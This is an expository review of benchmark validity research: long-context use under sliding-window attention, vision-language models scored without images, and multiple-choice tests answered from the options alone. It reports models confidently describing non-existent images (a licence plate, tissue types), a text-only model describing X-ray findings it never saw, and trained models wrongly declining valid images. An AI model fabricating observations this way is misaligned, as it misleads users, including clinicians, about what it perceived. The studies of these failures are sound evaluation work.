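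Perplexity gives every token equal weight, so a large loss on a few tokens barely changes the average. The 1% gap corresponds to about 0.01 in average log-probability. The gap would be the same size if the windowed model matched the full model on 239 of every 240 tokens and gave the remaining one a tenth of the probability that the full model gave it. Those few tokens could be the names, dates and figures that a question asks about.

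Sun, Krishna and colleagues had already noticed the pattern in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021). They tested the Routing Transformer, a 490M-parameter model with an 8,192-token context, on books published before 1919. Its perplexity stopped improving once it had about 2,000 tokens of preceding text, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the more distant tokens barely changed average perplexity. A version of the model with only local attention stopped improving at about 1,000 tokens. The gap between the two versions stayed nearly constant however much text they had, so most of the Routing Transformer's advantage came from better use of nearby words.

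Distant text did help with a few kinds of token. It improved the model's predictions of words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and of the later pieces of words split into several tokens, such as the "cade" and "ro" of "Trocadero". Predictions improved more for novels than for textbooks and magazines. In one book, the model had learned to number the chapters. When the researchers changed the heading "Chapter IV", 2,300 tokens back, to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" of the next heading rose by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of over 20,000. These cases mostly involve copying or counting, and the researchers concluded that the models used distant text superficially at best.

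Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, showed that models with the same perplexity can differ in how much they use distant text. They tried more than 40 values of the setting that controls how quickly one transformer's attention fades with distance. Versions with the same perplexity differed greatly in how well they retrieved a fact from a long text and in how much their internal representations changed when the researchers shuffled the distant text.

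Vakilian and colleagues measured the imbalance directly, token by token. They define the minimal context length of a token as the shortest stretch of immediately preceding text from which the model predicts that token correctly and confidently. For a text *s* and its true next token *t*,

MCL(s | t) = the smallest ℓ for which top(last ℓ tokens of s) = t and p₁ − p₂ ≥ 0.2

where top(·) is the token the model thinks most likely, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of its first and second choices. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on news, encyclopedia articles, stories, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

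That figure covers only tokens that the model already predicts correctly and confidently. The filter reasonably excludes tokens that nobody could predict, since they have no meaningful context length, but it also excludes any token that depends on distant text the model failed to use. The share of all tokens that need distant text could therefore be higher. The search also started at 32 tokens, eight times the narrowest window in the MesaNet experiment, so it can't show how often four tokens would be enough.

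The result also depends on what counts as a sufficient context. Suppose a meeting transcript ends with "we will meet again on". Given the last 32 tokens, a model assigns 60% to Thursday and 20% to Friday. Given the whole transcript, it assigns 95% to Thursday. If the answer is Thursday, the minimal context length is 32, because the model's first choice is right and leads by 40 points. That length doesn't reflect the effect of the earlier text, which removes most of the model's remaining uncertainty.

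For this reason, Vakilian and colleagues introduced a second, distribution-aware version. It finds the shortest ending that gives nearly the same probabilities as the whole text, without using the true next token. They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, and tried limits of 0.2 and 0.1. The two predictions in the transcript example are about 0.3 apart, so the short ending would exceed both limits.

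With the looser limit, short contexts still dominated, but less than before. With the stricter limit, the distribution became much flatter and in places U-shaped. Many predictions needed only a short ending of the text, while many others, mainly from the shorter texts, needed nearly all of it. Distant text therefore often changes how sure a model is without changing its first choice, an effect missed by benchmarks that record only the first choice.

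If most training tokens can be predicted from nearby text, models may learn to rely on it even where it misleads them. The researchers tested this by comparing the model's predictions from the last 32 tokens with those from the whole text. Where the two differed strongly, the researchers raised the probability of the tokens that were more likely given the whole text. This improved answers to questions about long documents, which suggests that the models had the distant information but gave it too little weight.

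### Window tests on larger models

The largest model in the MesaNet experiment has 1 billion parameters. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* tests models with up to 72 billion, but it masks attention in already trained models instead of retraining them. Each token could attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. Keeping the first four prevents the collapse caused by missing attention sinks. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the masked models kept an average of 99% of their raw scores. Llama 3.1 70B's average score fell from 79.1% to 78.2%, which is 98% retention after subtracting the 33.3% expected from guessing.

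These models do well enough on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande to rule out the explanation that the tests are too hard. Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.4% on ARC-Challenge with full attention and 61.2% with the window. On WinoGrande it scored 81.6% and 81.7%. But a WinoGrande question is usually a sentence or two and fits inside 60 tokens, so the mask removed little or nothing that mattered. The comparison confirms that such benchmarks can't measure the use of distant text, but it doesn't show that a large model could answer them with four-token attention.

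HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the best continuation of a short description, also went from global to local. It was in the global set in the MesaNet experiment, but Llama 3.1 70B lost only 0.3 points on it under the 64-token mask. The 1B MesaNet control with a 64-token window also kept 92% of its above-chance score. A benchmark can be global for a 4-token window and local for a 64-token one, so the label means little without the window size.

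Scores fell more on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 78.9% to 73.2%, a retention of 89%. The test puts five solved examples before each question, and most of that text lies outside the window.

The mask lowered accuracy far more when the models had to write out a solution. On GSM8K word problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 75.1% with full attention and 0.0% with a 64-token window. Windows of 128, 256 and 512 tokens raised this to 4.8%, 29.6% and 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B recovered almost completely, rising from 2.7% with 64 tokens to 49.2% with 512, compared with 50.8% with full attention.

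One likely cause is that the problem leaves the attention window as the model writes. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes this failure in longer reasoning tasks, where a model with a plain sliding window forgets which problem it is solving or which tools it can use. Its remedy keeps the opening prompt visible throughout. A second possible cause is that the models were never trained with such a mask, so training never required them to pass the problem along from token to token.

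Retraining can test the second explanation. In *Architecture-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) converted a 1.5B-parameter mathematics model to use attention windows of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They fine-tuned each version, and one with full attention, on 42 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The full-attention model averaged 48.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, while the versions with 2,000-, 4,000- and 8,000-token windows averaged 30.8%, 39.6% and 42.5%, respectively. At that point, the results seemed to show that mathematical reasoning needs attention over many thousands of tokens.

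The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, in which each model writes its own solutions and is trained to favor the successful ones. After 900 steps, the full-attention model averaged 65.9%, and the windowed models averaged 59.6%, 63.5% and 65.5%. Windowed models also train faster. With about the same computing time as the full-attention model, the 4,000-token version reached 66.0% and the 2,000-token version reached 63.4%.

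Liu and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the fine-tuning data, which consisted mostly of solutions written by full-attention models that could refer back to distant steps. A windowed model can't imitate such solutions well, but it can learn to keep the information it needs nearby. In support of this, they found that the models' solutions became more local after reinforcement learning, and that fine-tuning windowed models on solutions written by other windowed models also narrowed the gap substantially. The windows in these models are at least 500 times wider than four tokens, so the result doesn't show that the four-token model is any more capable.

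*InfiX-V1* found that replacing three out of four full-attention layers with windowed ones lowered performance, even though the remaining layers could still attend to the whole text. In tests on a 16B-parameter model, giving the windowed layers more key and value heads brought performance close to that of the full-attention version, and making those heads larger raised it above that level. Some of the loss from a narrow window may therefore come from having too little capacity to process nearby text. If a comparison changes only the window, this loss will be misread as a need for distant information.

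## Visual and medical benchmarks answered without the image

Removing the image from a visual question cuts off the image's information completely, whereas a narrow attention window still lets information from distant text reach the answer in several hops. Any above-chance score without the image must come from the wording of the question and its options, or from what the model learned in training.

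*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025, on six benchmarks. The researchers ran each benchmark with the images and again without them. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM contains specialist-level medical questions. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME contain questions about videos. The researchers left the prompts unchanged, so even without the images, the MedXpertQA-MM prompt still told the model to answer "based on the provided medical image".

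Models often fail to notice that an image is missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that did not exist, the models the researchers tested described the image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. Two models identified the tissue on the same non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle. The researchers call such a description a mirage. They define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as

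mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the image, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

### How much survives after correcting for chance

The mirage score is a ratio with no correction for chance. Asadi and colleagues give the number of correct answers without images for three models on three of the benchmarks, which is enough to calculate retention. Chance is 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four.

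| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

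The correction lowers the average from 64% to 47%, which is still high for tests of visual understanding. The counts also contradict the paper's claim that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy from images in every case. Images added 39.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's image-free score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and 36.7 points to its image-free score of 32.1% on MicroVQA.

Even this correction can be too small, as it was for BoolQ. Random guessing scores 39.5% on *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about three-dimensional brain scans, but giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 49.4% without the scans. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.5% with the scans, and clinicians scored 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only medical model scored 55.3%, only slightly more than the 52.0%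 from answering "no" every time.

Some of the accuracy that remains without the image comes from reasonable inference. A doctor who knows a patient's age and symptoms can often rule out several diagnoses before looking at a scan, and a model can do the same when the question describes the case. Some may also come from earlier exposure to the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. Their main runs named it, both with and without images.

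A model can score high without images and still use them when it has them. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, separates four outcomes for each question: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 50% without. Adding the images may have corrected 10% of its answers and left the rest unchanged, or it may have corrected 25% and spoiled 15%. Retention is the same in both cases, but the images affect far more answers in the second.

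A question that the model answers correctly both with and without the image remains ambiguous, since the model could have used the image when it was available and relied on the text when it wasn't. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for evidence in the model's internal activations, but it still has to label its training examples by comparing the answers from the two conditions.

### Why models answer without objecting

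Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way these models learn. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

L_text − L_best = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given the image as well. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is the information the image adds about the answer.

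The more predictable the answer is from a question's wording, the less a model gains in training from learning to read the image. For example, a question might have two possible answers, with the image always showing which is right. Using the image then lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, if the wording leaves both answers equally likely, but by only 0.33 if the wording alone makes one 90% likely. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering such questions.

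Benchmarks vary widely in how predictable their answers are without the image. Ahmed and colleagues found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames. An average over several benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to any one of them.

### Silent removal and instructed guessing

Asadi and colleagues removed images without telling the model, but it is more common to say that the image is missing and ask the model to guess. They compared the two methods using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. For the second, they added a sentence saying the image was missing, followed by "Take your best guess based on your knowledge" and a request for the model's reasons.

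Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects and instructed guessing did in five, with two tied. If the two conditions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times.

The images were missing in both conditions, so the drop can't come from losing visual information. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess becomes cautious and reasons openly about which option is most likely, whereas a model that proceeds as if it had the image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is plausible, since the prompt without the instruction to guess looks like an ordinary benchmark question and may trigger whatever the model has learned about such questions. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the added instruction changed several things at once.

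Benchmark designers who use instructed guessing to find questions that don't need an image will miss some. MicroVQA's designers used this kind of check to remove language shortcuts, yet GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly after silent removal, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

A model that has learned to decline can have the opposite problem and refuse questions about good images. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to answer questions when given the correct image and to decline when given a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind. Before training, the models treated the blank or wrong image as valid evidence 45 to 88% of the time, and afterwards 3 to 18%. But the trained models also sometimes declined when the image was correct, at rates of 3.5 to 25% across four training runs of one model.

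A model that declines every question with a missing image will score zero on a blind test, even if it relies mostly on the text whenever an image is present. Swapping in another image of the same kind, such as a different patient's chest X-ray, tests such a model better because the swap is harder to detect. Most of the remaining failures in the experiment were of this kind.

### What a text-only model can learn from a benchmark

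Asadi and colleagues also tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions after training on its text alone. They used ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set. They then tested it on questions it had not seen, including a private test set. It outscored all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations described findings on X-rays it had never received, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

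The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. The fine-tuning must have taught it patterns that the training and test questions share, such as which findings tend to be correct answers and how wrong options are usually worded.

This result is much stronger evidence about ReXVQA than about how the model compares with doctors. The small model had trained on 100,000 examples in the test's style, an advantage the doctors lacked. The human sample was also small. *ReXVQA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best of three radiology residents scored 77.3% on 200 cases. With 200 answers, that score has a margin of error of about six points either way. The result also doesn't mean that the larger multimodal models took the same shortcut, because they had not necessarily trained on ReXVQA.

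Many benchmarks have no separate training set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to run the same check on the test questions themselves. They split the test into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the held-out one. Every question then has a score from a model that did not train on it. The amount learned is

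Δ = score after training on the other parts − score of the same model before training

The second term accounts for what the model already knew. The provocative title refers only to this audit, which the researchers want benchmark designers to run before release.

The researchers used Qwen2-7B, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. On VSI-Bench, which covers the layout of rooms shown in videos, its score rose by 17.9 points, from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, which includes questions about depth in pictures, it rose by 13.1 points, from 47.3 to 60.3. The CV-Bench gain was less stable, varying between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the procedure.

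These gains come from patterns in the questions and answers. Both benchmarks use question templates, and over half the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can estimate the size of a dishwasher well without seeing it because dishwashers barely vary in size.

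On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, by contrast, training on the other questions lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 0.7 points, so there was little to learn from the test set. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. It probably relied on general knowledge acquired in training, and rebalancing the answers would do little to reduce its score.

An ordinary blind test can miss patterns that a model could learn through training. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), a benchmark whose designers had filtered out questions that models could answer without images. Training then raised its VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and its MMStar score by 5.4.

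Models with normal access to the videos can learn these patterns too. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so learning the answer patterns alone could account for most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding.

They then made VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, using hand-written rules for each question type. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the widening came from which questions were removed.

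The debiased version still contains plenty of non-visual signal, as its blind score of 32.0 shows, and the researchers did not repeat their audit on the remaining questions. The rules also removed questions unevenly, including 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The gap hardly changed for models that had low blind scores to begin with.

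### A benchmark on which the score collapses

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 522 questions about what an image or video implies without showing it directly, such as why someone stops running after a bus. Each question has its own image or video, and none requires specialist knowledge. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. If chance is close to zero, it retained about 12% of its score.

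GPT-6 Astra attempted each question three times without the image or video. It passed only four questions on all three attempts, but 67 at least once. Many of these had two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. The model seems to have been guessing. Its score of 6.6% over three attempts means about 103 passes, so it passed roughly 28 questions twice and 35 once. If it had a 50% chance of passing about 77 questions on each attempt, it would be expected to pass about 29 twice, 29 once and 10 all three times. It passed only four all three times, so there is little sign of a group of questions it could reliably answer from the text.

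The cut differs from the one in *Mirage*, however. Guo and colleagues told the model to say so honestly if it lacked the information to answer, and not to guess. Silent removal might have produced a higher score. The model also had to write its own answers, with no options to choose from, which removes a large source of clues and lucky guesses. (Models can often do well from the options alone, even without the question.)

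Some multiple-choice benchmarks do require the image, though. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy without images fell close to chance. Medical models such as MedGemma-4B mostly chose "no pathology seen", so they scored high on healthy patients and very low on everyone else.

### B-Clean and its limits

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a remedy for existing benchmarks. Researchers first test every model they want to compare, using silent removal to withhold the images. They delete every question that any model answered correctly, then retest the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, if there is one, and delete any remaining questions that model answers correctly.

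B-Clean, applied without its optional step to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, left about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark: 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Accuracy with images was mostly lower on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

Many of the deleted questions may have been perfectly good. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right is

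1 − (4/5)³ = 49%

With four options, a question has a 58% chance of being deleted because of guessing alone. B-Clean would therefore delete around half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. It actually deleted about three-quarters, so the models did get some information from the text, but the number of deleted questions greatly overstates how much.

The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing, possibly because B-Clean deleted every question the model got right without the image. A model that ignored images would score zero on the remaining questions if it always gave the same answers, but 20% if it guessed afresh each time. There is no longer a single chance score to subtract, so retention can't be calculated. The text of the remaining questions also tended to lead all three models to a wrong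 answer.

Rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that non-visual inference had distorted the originals, but the new leads are small. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the full MMMU-Pro and trailed it by 1.1 points, or about five questions, on the cleaned version. The two also swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM, where they started only 0.4 points apart and ended about ten questions apart. The gap on MMMU-Pro may really have narrowed, but neither cleaned benchmark is large enough to show which model is better.

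Asadi and colleagues state that B-Clean supports only relative comparisons among the models used in the cleaning. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses a less strict rule. It deletes a question only when a group of models averages at least two-thirds on it without the image, so one lucky guess is not enough to remove it. This rule and a second filter, which removes questions that every model answered correctly, together removed 30% of the questions across 43 benchmarks.

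Neither rule guarantees that a new model will need the image. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows how badly such a filter can transfer to another model, using legal questions with only the answer options visible. Filtering reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's score to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same questions.

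## Multiple-choice tests answered without the question

A model can sometimes pick the right option on a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, as GPT-5.6 did with the legal questions. The wrong options may look different from the right one. A choices-only baseline tests for this by deleting the question and keeping the options.

The best-known early results come from natural language inference, where a system decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, the largest of their ten datasets, it scored 69.0%, while always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0%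 with a simpler classifier that uses only words and pairs of words. The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. A worker read a photo caption and had to write a sentence that contradicted it. Captions usually describe someone doing something, so a sentence starting with "Nobody" contradicts most of them. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions, so a classifier can learn to label "Nobody is playing music" a contradiction without seeing the caption.

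### What fine-tuning on the options finds

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues applied the same idea to modern benchmarks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if there was no training set, and scored it on items it had not trained on.

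| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, after fine-tuning | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (ten-option version) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The last column applies the usual correction for guessing, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. On MMMU-Pro, the model had neither the question nor the image.

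Some cues are easy to see. In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right option lists six cell components and most of the others list three. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, compared with four in MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell apart from right ones, which would fit the higher corrected score on MMLU-Pro.

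GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, made partly to remove questions that models could answer from the options alone. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better on GoldenSwag. Filtering can create new cues as it removes old ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had described. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the remaining sentences with "no" mostly belong to the other two classes, and the word becomes a clue to those instead.

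Fine-tuning measures how far the right options differ from the wrong ones. For a two-option test in which the right answer comes first half the time, the best accuracy any classifier could reach from the options is

best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between pairs with the right answer first and pairs with it second. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An accuracy of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 implies a TV of at least 0.66. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so Chandak and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds.

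### A cue in the data and a cue in use

When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% without fine-tuning, 13 points above guessing. After fine-tuning, it scored 31 points above guessing. Some of the improvement may come from practice at an unusual task, but most of it probably comes from patterns the model learned from the labelled examples. Those patterns were already in the benchmark, but the model made little use of them before fine-tuning.

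The 41% is therefore more a measure of MMLU-Pro than of Qwen3-4B. It matters most for models trained on the same benchmark or on similarly written questions, like the video model that gained almost as much on VSI-Bench without the video as with it. For a model without such training, the prompted score better indicates what it can do with the options alone. But a model that can use a cue may still ignore it when it has the question.

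In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, a model misses an obvious cue. An MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the tenth is "0" with no unit. Zero is correct because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. The choices-only classifier picked it. Gemma 3 27B, which was given the whole question, calculated the change for the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

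Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs that ordinary models used the cues. They split SNLI's test questions into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given the premise scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that this model relied partly on the same cues, although the first group may also be easier for other reasons. The model probably used the premise as well, since 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give.

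### Models that work out the missing question

A model can also do well on the options alone by inferring the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model identified trees as the only renewable resource, guessed that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. This required the same school science that the question was meant to test.

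Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that success without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the model or the benchmark. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. All scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

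The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces from ARC questions answered without the question, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. One researcher sorted the strategies into types, and a second independently labelled 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to guess the question.

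Where a trace included a guess at the question, the researchers checked whether the guess meant the same as the real question. On ARC, the guess matched in 83% of the traces that reached the right answer and 9% of those that reached a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Traces with shallow cues were less likely to end in a correct answer on ARC, but there was no clear difference on MMLU.

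A written trace may not describe how the model chose its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models mostly kept the same answer whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked. The researchers also altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana", and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks show that the traces are consistent with the answers, but not that the reasoning in a trace produced the answer. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence".

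Models score nearly as well without writing anything, which is one reason to doubt that their written guesses at the question account for most of their accuracy. When the question was missing, reasoning improved accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 or 27 (the paper gives both figures) when it was present. Given only ARC's answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.1% without reasoning and 53.5% with it. The models may infer the question internally with or without written reasoning, but they may also pick an option some other way and explain it afterwards.

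The other is that a correct answer makes the question easier to guess. If a model picks trees only because it is the odd one out, and then looks for a question that trees would answer, it can easily guess that the question is about renewable resources. If it picks aluminum, it will guess a question about metals. The model would then guess the question correctly more often when its answer was right, even if it didn't use the guess to choose the answer.

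People's performance gives the objection firmer support. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, removed the passage from reading tests and kept both the question and the options. On RACE++, a set of English exams for students in China, a model trained without the passages scored 57.3%, compared with 85.0% for one trained with them. That is a retention of 54%. To find the questions that the model could answer confidently without the passage, they converted its probabilities into an effective number of options:

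N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each option. N is 1 if the model gives all the probability to one option, 2 if it splits the probability evenly between two options, and 4 if it spreads it evenly over four.

Three graduate students then tried the same questions without the passage. They correctly answered 92% of the 100 questions the model was most confident about, and 32% of the 100 it was least confident about. The model's confidence seems to come largely from knowledge that people share. For example, one question asks for the name of Mina's sister, so anyone can rule out David. Some of what the model learned also carried over between tests. After training on RACE++ without passages, it scored 54.0% on COSMOSQA, a commonsense reading test, also without passages. A quirk of the RACE++ exams would be unlikely to help there. But the transfer was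 uneven, and a model trained on COSMOSQA scored only 27.8% on the logic test ReClor, barely above guessing.

How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. A model that infers a missing science question and answers it has shown that it knows some science, and the same applies to tests of dangerous knowledge. But a reading test is meant to measure whether the model can find the answer in the passage, and answering from general knowledge doesn't show that, even when people do it too.

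### How BenchMarker tells the two apart

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to automatically separate shallow shortcuts from cases where the model infers the question. In its example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and the soda can is correct. A model could use a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason.

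BenchMarker gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the answer options. Each model picks an answer and then guesses the question, and a judge model compares the guess with the real question. A right answer with a wrong guess counts as a shortcut, and a majority vote of the three models decides the result for each item. The researchers tested possible judges against 271 human labels. GPT-5 matched the labels 82% of the time, close to the 84% agreement between two human annotators.

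BenchMarker checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, where models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but BenchMarker found shortcuts in only 6%. The shortcut rate was 4% for CommonsenseQA, 9% for MMLU, 20% for PIQA and 23% for SocialIQA. HellaSwag's rate is less certain because the paper gives 14% in one table and 31% in another.

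BenchMarker can miss shortcuts. The model gives its answer before guessing the question, so a model that chose the soda can because it was the only drink could then guess a question about recycling and be judged to have inferred it. Asking for the question first, or having a second model answer the guessed question, would be a stricter test. A model may also remember the question from training, which the judge could not distinguish from inferring it. BenchMarker's web searches found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, 45% of MMLU's and 38% of ARC's.

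The tool can also count luck as a shortcut. If a model guesses right with probability *p* and has no idea what the question was, the chance that at least two out of three such models guess right is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If the models guess independently, luck alone would produce a rate of 16% with four options, 26% with three and 50% with two. SocialIQA has three options per question, PIQA two and MMLU four, so their rates of 23%, 20% and 9% are all below what guessing would produce. These rates alone are not evidence of shortcuts, but the benchmarks may still contain some, because luck plays a part only where the models can't work out the missing question. SuperGPQA's 10% is harder to explain by luck, which would account for only about 3% with ten options.

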